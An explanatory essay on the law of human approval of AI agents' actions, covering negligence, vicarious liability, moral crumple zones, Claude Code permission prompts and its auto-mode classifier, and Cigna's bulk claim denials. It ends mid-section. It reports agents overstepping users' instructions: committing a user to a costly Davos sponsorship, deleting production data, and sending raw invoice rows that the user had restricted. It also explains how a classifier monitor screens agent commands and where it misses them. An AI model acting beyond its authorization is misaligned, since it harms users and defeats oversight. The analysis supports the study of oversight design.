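# Human approval of AI agents' actions: reasonable care, rubber-stamping and who takes the blame

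## Approval checkpoints, reasonable care and misplaced blame

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or filing documents, as well as producing text. Organizations that give agents consequential work often add an approval checkpoint, where the process stops until a person approves or refuses the next step. Lawyers and engineers call the wider arrangement a "human in the loop", and regulators often call for it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that over forty government policies require some human oversight of algorithms. It is less clear whether an approval amounts to reasonable care, the level of precaution that negligence law requires, when the person giving it is overloaded or simply trusts the machine. That person may also be blamed for something they could barely control.

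Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs an agent that reads laboratory results and drafts prescription changes. The agent drafts an order for ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. The software pauses and shows a summary to a pharmacist, who has ninety more orders waiting and clicks "approve" after four seconds. The patient bleeds and suffers a lasting injury.

The pharmacist, who is the reviewer here, may be at fault for approving an order without reading it. So may the manager who let the queue grow that long. The hospital is the deployer, the organization that uses the system and decides how to supervise it. It would be at fault for relying on a check that it had reason to know did not work. The developer may have built an agent prone to tenfold errors, or a summary screen that left out the previous dose. All four could be liable together, since tort law (the law of civil wrongs) has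 long had ways to split damages among several wrongdoers, as Yao points out in *Acting with AI* (2026).

Yao discusses a case from the *New York Times* in which there was no checkpoint. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The organizers threatened to bar him when he could not pay, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. For Yao, the legal question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that Heyneman shared or a means the agent chose without asking him. If a confirmation screen had shown him the sponsorship and he had tapped "yes" half asleep, he would find it much harder to argue that he never authorized the payment, even if he had understood it no better.

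### Who pays when a reviewer is careless

Someone who sues in negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and harm. The injured patient can easily show duty and harm, since hospitals and pharmacists plainly owe patients care and the bleeding is on record. The dispute is over whether the pharmacist fell below the standard of a reasonable pharmacist (breach) and whether a careful reading would have stopped the order (causation). It might not have if the summary screen left out the old dose.

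American courts often decide what counts as a breach using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. If a second look costs $5 of staff time and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20,000 injury, it prevents an average loss of $20, so skipping it is negligent under the test.

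A hospital might answer that every other hospital supervises its agents the same way. Courts accept industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they are not bound by it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, although tug owners did not generally provide them. An entire industry can settle on a cheap practice when outsiders bear the losses. Courts defer somewhat more to professionals. Under English law, a court will want expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, considers that question "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

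AI agents complicate negligence claims because negligence covers only foreseeable harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the easy example of a user who tells an agent to send an email and can foresee that it will open the app, write the text and press send. An unusual route to a loosely worded goal is harder to foresee. Strict liability would avoid this problem because it needs no proof of fault, but US courts often refuse to treat software as a product. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how claimants must then rely on negligence, where the foreseeability problem remains. Human approval makes some of these cases easier for courts, because judges have dealt for centuries with people who sign documents without reading them.

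Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* describes this liability as resting on the relationship alone. The main limit is that US courts hold an employer liable only for torts within the scope of employment (Geistfeld, 2024), which excludes many acts an employee commits for private motives. The hospital employs its pharmacist to approve orders, so a careless approval does not normally free the hospital from compensating the victim. The pharmacist is liable too, though most claimants would rather pursue the hospital because it has the insurance.

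Adding a human reviewer to avoid being sued can backfire on a firm, because it gives a victim a way to seek compensation from the employer that a fully automated process would not. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarizes the Taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because an AI is not a legal person and cannot itself commit a wrong. An employer can, however, be vicariously liable for a member of staff who misuses one.

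To use this route, though, the claimant must first show that the employee was negligent, as UNC School of Government's *Accidents Happen, But Who's Responsible?* explains. If the pharmacist proves that no reasonable person could have checked ninety orders in the time allowed, the hospital has no employee negligence to be liable for. The patient must then base the claim on the hospital's own conduct: its staffing, its targets and its choice of screen.

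### Where a sign-off still protects the firm

A rubber stamp is an approval given without an assessment that could have changed the outcome. An organization may still want one. If it keeps a human approval mainly because the approval helps it deny or reduce its own fault, the approval is a liability shield. Such a shield works in several places despite vicarious liability.

In an argument over the hospital's own conduct, a record that a qualified person approved every order is evidence that the hospital took a precaution. The patient then has to show that the precaution wasn't a real one. The same record can also hurt the hospital. Yao proposes making the log of exchanges between person and agent the main evidence in these cases, and a log full of four-second approvals would be hard for the hospital to explain.

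Human approval protects a company better against punishment than against compensation claims. Criminal negligence takes far more than an ordinary slip; English law requires disregard for life and safety so serious that it amounts to a crime. A company that had a reviewer at every step looks careless at worst, while a reviewer who wasn't paying attention may look criminal. After Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company settled with the victim's family. Punitive damages, which US courts add to compensation as punishment, usually require malice or recklessness. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that an employer's good-faith efforts to comply with discrimination law can protect it from punitive damages for its managers' decisions. A written policy of human review would be obvious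 evidence for that kind of defence.

Other rules apply only when no human takes part. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation places extra duties on "solely automated" decisions with significant effects, so a firm has a reason to add a person, though scholars disagree about how much that person must do. Crootof and colleagues found the same incentive in US medical regulation. A 2016 statute exempts some software from the costly approval process for medical devices if it only advises a health professional who can review the basis for its advice. The Duke University team behind a sepsis alert system worked with regulators to make sure its system qualified. Public bodies also benefit from adding a person, because a claim that an algorithm denied someone a fair procedure is harder to win once an official has signed the decision. Teachers in Houston successfully made such a claim against an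 opaque algorithm that rated them.

The reviewer's employment status also matters. If the pharmacist is a self-employed locum, the hospital may not be vicariously liable, because that liability does not normally extend to the acts of independent contractors. PastPaperHero's *NCBE MBE negligence employees and other agents*, a set of notes for the US bar exam, lists the main exceptions, including especially dangerous work and "nondelegable" duties, which an organization cannot discharge by giving the task to someone else. The Taskforce gives a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely as an example, and considers a hospital likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes in breach of that duty, even if the decision to use the AI was not negligent. Using a locum would therefore protect this hospital less than it would protect, say, a software company.

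A licensed professional has a separate duty and insurance policy, and can lose their licence. Crootof and colleagues consider a physician who follows a wrong algorithmic diagnosis more likely to be liable than the algorithm's developer, though they call the law unsettled. They think this gives developers a reason to avoid products that diagnose on their own. IDx-DR is one of the few products that do, and its developer carries malpractice insurance for that reason.

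### Three ways to miss an error

Researchers who study pilots and control-room staff use three terms for what goes wrong at a checkpoint, and writers on AI law often don't distinguish between them.

Automation bias is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow automated advice or overlook problems the system fails to flag. The pharmacist sees the old dose on the screen, notices that the new one looks high, and approves it because the system is usually right. Complacency occurs earlier in the review, when the pharmacist never looks at the old dose, having stopped checking a system that has been reliable for months. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare problems as monitoring goes on. It can occur without trust in a machine, and even in tasks that don't involve one, so a pharmacist who distrusts the agent completely will still catch fewer bad orders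 in the third hour than in the first.

The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a break helps a tired reviewer but does little for a trusting one. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the digest of a Harvard law journal, illustrates automation bias with a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, past a clearly marked safe one, although they had already seen the robot malfunction. His example of the vigilance decrement, the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, fits less well. The pilots did not notice that the automatic throttle had failed, but the aircraft came down within minutes of take-off, too soon for a long watch to have tired them, so complacency seems the better term.

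### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with complex automated systems can instead protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when the system fails. This may happen by accident or by design. Elish's term is more specific than scapegoating and describes a structure in which control has spread across designers, managers and machines while responsibility has stayed with the nearest operator.

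Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and water drained out of the system. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full and concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

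Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Yet managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and workers had cut corners when testing the valves because their superiors told them to.

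Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots in a mode that lacked the usual protections against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which makes a stall worse. The other pushed his stick forward, but neither could feel the other's inputs through the Airbus controls. At the most extreme angles, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The sequence took four minutes and twenty seconds. French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of system feedback, training and crew response, while American news coverage led with the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors iced up and had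 begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces the pattern to the rules. US regulation makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, however little of the flying the pilot does. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the autopilot does this and the handover still fails, only the pilot can be at fault under the rules. An approval checkpoint assigns blame in the same way. If the agent asked for approval and the person gave it, the software met its specification, so the blame falls on the person.

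She does not claim this always happens. In the 1980s a computerized radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the story reached the public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software fault.

An obvious objection is that some operators really are at fault, and Elish concedes much of this. She writes that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island without a doubt led to the accident and made it worse, and that the Air France pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover with a basic manoeuvre. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person may fairly bear responsibility if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo,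 Müller and colleagues (2025) warn against scapegoating but make an exception for people who act maliciously or with serious negligence. They add that even then designers should have built in safeguards against such behaviour.

Elish's evidence is also limited, because she works from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, and she sets legal liability aside to study public perception. The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which Crootof and colleagues describe at length, is stronger evidence about formal blame. A confusing touchscreen let sailors transfer steering between stations without realizing it, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody who had developed or deployed the navigation system faced any known consequences, and the Navy later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version.

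None of these people was working at an approval checkpoint, where the process stops until someone decides. The pharmacist faces no emergency like a falling aircraft and could, in principle, take ten minutes over one order, which makes a careless approval harder to excuse. Any hurry comes from the queue, which the hospital controls. But the pharmacist also has very little power. Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial monitoring" for setups where a person can only let the machine proceed or halt it, and they observe that such simple arrangements make it comparatively easy to tie an outcome to the person. Each click also leaves a clear record, so the reviewers with the least influence over the result can be the easiest to blame.

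### What the person is there to do

Judging whether a reviewer did the job requires knowing what the job was, and Crootof and colleagues find that policymakers rarely specify it. In what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", a regulator sees a weakness in the machine, adds a human who lacks that weakness, and assumes that their strengths will add up. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They also set out nine roles that a human in the loop may serve, several of which can overlap in one person. A rubber stamp is adequate for some of these roles but useless for others.

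| Role | What the person is for | Does a rubber stamp serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors and bias, or fitting the output to the situation | No |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down | No |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | Only in appearance |
| Dignitary | Sparing people judgment by a machine alone | Hardly |
| Accountability | Being someone to hold liable or to censure | Yes |
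| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | A little |
| Warm body | Keeping a human job | Yes |
| Interface | Linking the system to its users | Partly |

A hospital that advertises its pharmacist as corrective, and staffs the post for accountability, has misdescribed its own safeguard.

Human reviewers can correct some of an automated system's errors. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong. The gap suggests that reviewers stopped many wrong accusations, although some of it may reflect other differences between the two groups of cases. Even so, a process that gets 44% of its accusations wrong falls well short of reasonable care.

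Htin's central proposal is that negligence law should treat deployers as negligent, at least in high-risk uses, if they put a person in the loop without designing the work around human limits. He would expect some deliberate friction, such as making judges record their own reasoning before they see a risk score. He would also want reviewers to see when the model is outside the range of its training data, and to practise on cases where it fails. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume the developers negligent unless they could show that they had followed a recognized risk-management process. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor their systems and report serious failures to a central database.

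Htin argues that Hand's test breaks down without such duties. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, asking the doctor to verify its output imposes a nearly infinite burden, so the burden of precaution (B) can never be less than the expected harm. That seems right for the doctor, but it does not follow for the hospital, which can take other precautions at ordinary prices. Suppose its pharmacy handles 100,000 orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and each dangerous order that slips through costs $50,000 in injuries. With a catch rate (the share of bad items that reviewers stop) of 20%, eight slip through, at a cost of $400,000. If spending $150,000 on more staff and a better screen raises the catch rate to 70%, three slip through, at a cost of $150,000. The hospital would have prevented $250,000 of injuries for $150,000, so under Hand's test it was negligent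 not to spend the money. Neither the hospital nor the patient's lawyer can do this calculation unless somebody has measured the catch rate, which is a good argument for Htin's reporting duty.

Employers can already be directly liable for negligent supervision, so the proposal is less radical than it may sound. Its weak point is the safe harbour, under which a developer's compliance with any widely recognized standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care. For deployers, Htin recommends published frameworks, including a list of 36 questions from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group. This approach is in tension with *The T.J. Hooper*, because an industry with lax customs can also write lax standards. A hospital could answer all 36 questions while leaving the pharmacist four seconds per order. The patient could still rebut the evidence, but she would need the approval logs,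 which the hospital holds.

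## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Programmers who use coding agents can be asked to approve an action dozens of times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent sold by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands, and one short command can run a test, install a package or erase a disk. In 2026 Anthropic measured how many dangerous requests such approval prompts stop.

### From prompts to a classifier

Suppose a developer asks the agent to find out why a test fails. The agent reads a few files and then proposes to run the test. The program stops, prints the command and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. If the developer approves, the command runs, and the agent reads the output and picks its next step, which may bring up another prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default used to require approval for every file write and every shell command.

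Many developers stopped answering Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming people's files, found that automatic approval was involved in 80 of them. The users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

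Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that judges a command before it runs. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, sets out the order of checks. Rules written by the developer or an administrator come first and can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. Reading files and editing those inside the project mostly go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which by default blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and the sending of sensitive data to outsiders, among many other things.

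The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier that a risky command was fine. In the design it describes, a quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts come back and the developer has to decide.

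Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and later on the remaining plans. Sessions still start with manual prompts at organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

### One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions

Before the change, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

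The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers let through, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier let through. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
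| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring every command to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers would have added only six catches, fewer than expected if the two checks were unrelated. Had they refused the 116 commands the classifier missed at the same 13.6% rate as everything else, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed probably also looked harmless to people, and a second check adds little when it misses the same commands as the first.

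The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Developers call this approval fatigue, meaning that after enough prompts people stop looking closely at what they approve. It could be a vigilance decrement, complacency or both, and the study cannot separate them. Some of the fall may also come from a change in which testers were counted, because those who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor timed the swap.

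Anthropic also cites users' approval of 97% of permission prompts (93% in an earlier figure) as a sign of reflexive clicking. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because when most commands are safe, the approval rate is almost no guide to the share of dangerous commands that users catch. If a developer answers 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous, and approves 970, the 30 refusals might include all ten dangerous commands or none of them. A reviewer who refused only the ten dangerous commands would have an approval rate of 99%, and so would look more careless despite making no mistakes.

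The vendor planted the bad items because measuring a catch rate requires knowing which items are bad. Any deployer could test its own staff the same way, and the planted errors can also serve as training.

### Weighing a vendor's own numbers

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent, and an agent that stops less often gets more use. In *Running auto mode in production*, a piece on Anthropic's product blog about customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands. It also omits how many harmless commands each side refused during the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

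When Anthropic described the classifier's design, it reported that in earlier tests the classifier had wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Heyneman's accidental sponsorship in Davos raised the same problem of whether a loose instruction covers a drastic step. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

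Willison (2026), an independent software developer, readily agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation.

The human figure is at least as doubtful as the classifier's. The testers had nothing at stake, because the code wasn't theirs and they were working in a test environment, where approving a destructive command may be careless or may be reasonable. Working programmers also make this distinction. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 82% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 31% said they took more care at work than on personal projects. On the other hand, the testers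 may have taken more care because they knew someone was watching. On balance, 13.6% is probably too low for a professional working on live systems, though nobody knows by how much.

Evidence from outside Anthropic also supports the general finding. Only 48% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said that they read permission requests carefully, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

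Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, against 43% of the others. Heavy users hear about more problems and click more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than their peers, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply to other developers. Still, the results suggest that firms cannot rely on warning reviewers about the dangers.

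Anthropic's other comparison, from real use in May and June 2026, is much weaker. Staff took sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

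Both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions, 63 of those would contain serious harm. If they flagged 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, 72 would, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates needed to compare the two modes.

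The users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand whenever he works on production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more production damage because they contain more production work. Conclusions should rest almost entirely on the experiment, which avoids both problems because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

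### Commands, plans and consequences

Before a large task, Claude Code can present a plan in ordinary prose. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. These figures don't measure how often users catch dangerous actions, because people often reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach, and nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. The contrast does show that the same people will push back when they have something they can judge.

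A single command gives developers very little to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval screens of existing products and finds that the most common kind, a raw command on one line, contains the least information. Plans and "diffs", which mark the lines that an edit would change, contain the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands.

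An earlier step can make a harmless-looking request dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

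In a test of four permission screens, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The last screen contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two, such as that the agent was about to send an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. With this screen, people approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The further gain from organizing them could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

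With the better screens, approval of legitimate requests also fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take almost two hours, so a better screen is practical only with far fewer prompts. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which must have kept people alert. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation could dominate once violations are rare. Even with their plainest screen, the catch rate was 45%, over three times that of Anthropic's testers, who saw one bad command in a long run of harmless ones.

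Asking people for approval less often does not by itself make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, a model approved eight acceptable actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked only 53.9%, despite having fewer prompts and a much higher share of overreach among them.

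A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and did worst, blocking about 40%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Some of it was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But this group also approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages.

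The timing of checks matters as well as their number. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats deciding when to check as a problem of minimizing time. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without error only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If step 2 goes wrong and the user looks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a check after step 3, it redoes only two, but each check also takes the user's time.

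For each possible gap between checks, their model adds the time to confirm the result to the expected time lost to an error. That expected loss is the chance that the first mistake falls at a given step, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it and redo the work from there. The model then works backwards from the final step to find the schedule with the lowest total.

In a test with 48 people, this schedule cut the time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred it. It saved about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but when the agent went wrong late, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. These results support showing the user a plan or an early result, but they are a poor guide to dangerous commands, because the model counts only time, and wiping a database does far more harm than the loss of the minutes spent redoing the work.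 Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

These studies suggest asking users for approval less often and showing them more information each time. Users would review the plan at the start, and later only the rare actions that would be hard to undo, along with their consequences. None of the studies tested this whole arrangement on professionals who see a dangerous request once a month.

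### What remains of the reasonable-care defence

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records with a command that a developer approved at the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. The customer sues the developer's employer for negligence, and the employer answers that a person approved every action.

Before August 2026 that answer had some force, because per-command approval was the product's default and the employer could point to industry custom. It is much weaker now that the vendor has announced that people click through these prompts, that long sessions make this worse and that the product includes a better check. The employer is in much the same position as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, who could have equipped their tugs with radios but didn't.

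Hand's test gives a similar result. Suppose the employer's agents propose ten dangerous commands a year, each of which would cause $20,000 in damage. Prompts alone, which catch 13.6% of them, would leave about $173,000 in damage a year. The classifier alone would leave about $22,000, and it costs little to run. If the experiment's rates hold for this firm, relying only on prompts would therefore be negligent.

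Requiring approval for every command, in addition to running the classifier, would prevent about $1,100 more in losses. If 20 developers each answer 50 prompts a day and spend five seconds on each, the prompts take about 300 hours a year, which costs $24,000 at $80 an hour. On these numbers, a firm that drops the prompts and keeps the classifier has not been careless.

The catch rates also matter for causation. A claimant who complains that the firm removed human approval must show that approval would have prevented the harm, and at a catch rate of 13.6% it probably wouldn't have. Causation is easier to show if the complaint is that the firm never turned on the classifier, which at 89% probably would have prevented the harm. A court would want evidence about the particular command as well as the average. The firm can reply that its own engineers are better than paid testers, but it would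 need to have measured their performance.

None of this justifies leaving every decision to the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the kind of change behind Amazon's Kiro outage. It also warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. An employer that let an agent change live systems with no human check would have to explain why it ignored the manufacturer's advice. The precaution takes little effort, because administrators can keep auto mode and still require a prompt for specific commands.

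Anthropic's own experiment found that people catch one dangerous command in seven, so that advice makes sense only if a few deliberate reviews work better than hundreds of reflexive ones. Anthropic assumed this when it introduced the classifier, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The assumption is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A hurried engineer may still rubber-stamp a forced prompt, even a rare one, if it shows a single raw command.

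When the classifier allows a harmful command, the developer has not approved it and may never have seen it. To hold the employer vicariously liable, a claimant must find a careless employee, such as a developer who gave a vague instruction while the agent had access to production passwords, or an administrator who listed too many outside systems as trusted. Otherwise the claim rests on the employer's own choices about permission modes, access and records. Those records may be sparse, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

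Anthropic built both the agent and the check on the agent's actions, so it is an obvious second defendant. Its published miss rates and warnings would help it argue that customers knew the check's limits, but would also make it hard to claim that a miss was unforeseeable.

The developer may still end up with the blame. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," the Gusto engineer tells Vorwerck. That is fair in his case, because he decides case by case when to check by hand. But the same rule would put somebody who accepted the default setting and never saw the command in a moral crumple zone, with even less control than a prompt gives. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues for assigning responsibility only where control exists. On that principle, developers would answer for their instructions and any access they gave the agent, while the employer and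 the vendor would answer for the decision to let such commands run unseen.

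## Cigna's doctors and bulk denials of insurance claims

American health insurers collected human approvals in bulk long before anyone used a coding agent. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctor is the human approver. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors signed these rejections in batches using a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis").

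PxDx looks up billing codes in a fixed list. It doesn't learn or choose its next step, so it is not an AI agent. The legal question is the same, though, because the rules require a doctor to make the decision, and the doctor signs a decision that software has already produced.

### From billing code to denial letter

The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the process in 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former staff. After a patient has a test or treatment, the doctor's office bills Cigna, giving one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. The software checks whether Cigna accepts that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software marks the claim for denial and adds it to a batch for a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. The medical director signs the batch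 electronically without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials. The patient then gets a letter with the medical director's name on it.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these letters. His doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

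Cigna built the system to save money. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at it. Many of the bills were no larger than that, so Cigna used to pay them without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. That is less than the cost of processing an ordinary denial, so the plan made sense only if the doctor spent almost no time on each one. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, which meant that the other 95% would get no medical review beyond the doctor's signature.

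### 300,000 reviews in 100 hours

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that average pace. One colleague denied more than 80,000 and another more than 63,000, so the three doctors account for most of the total.

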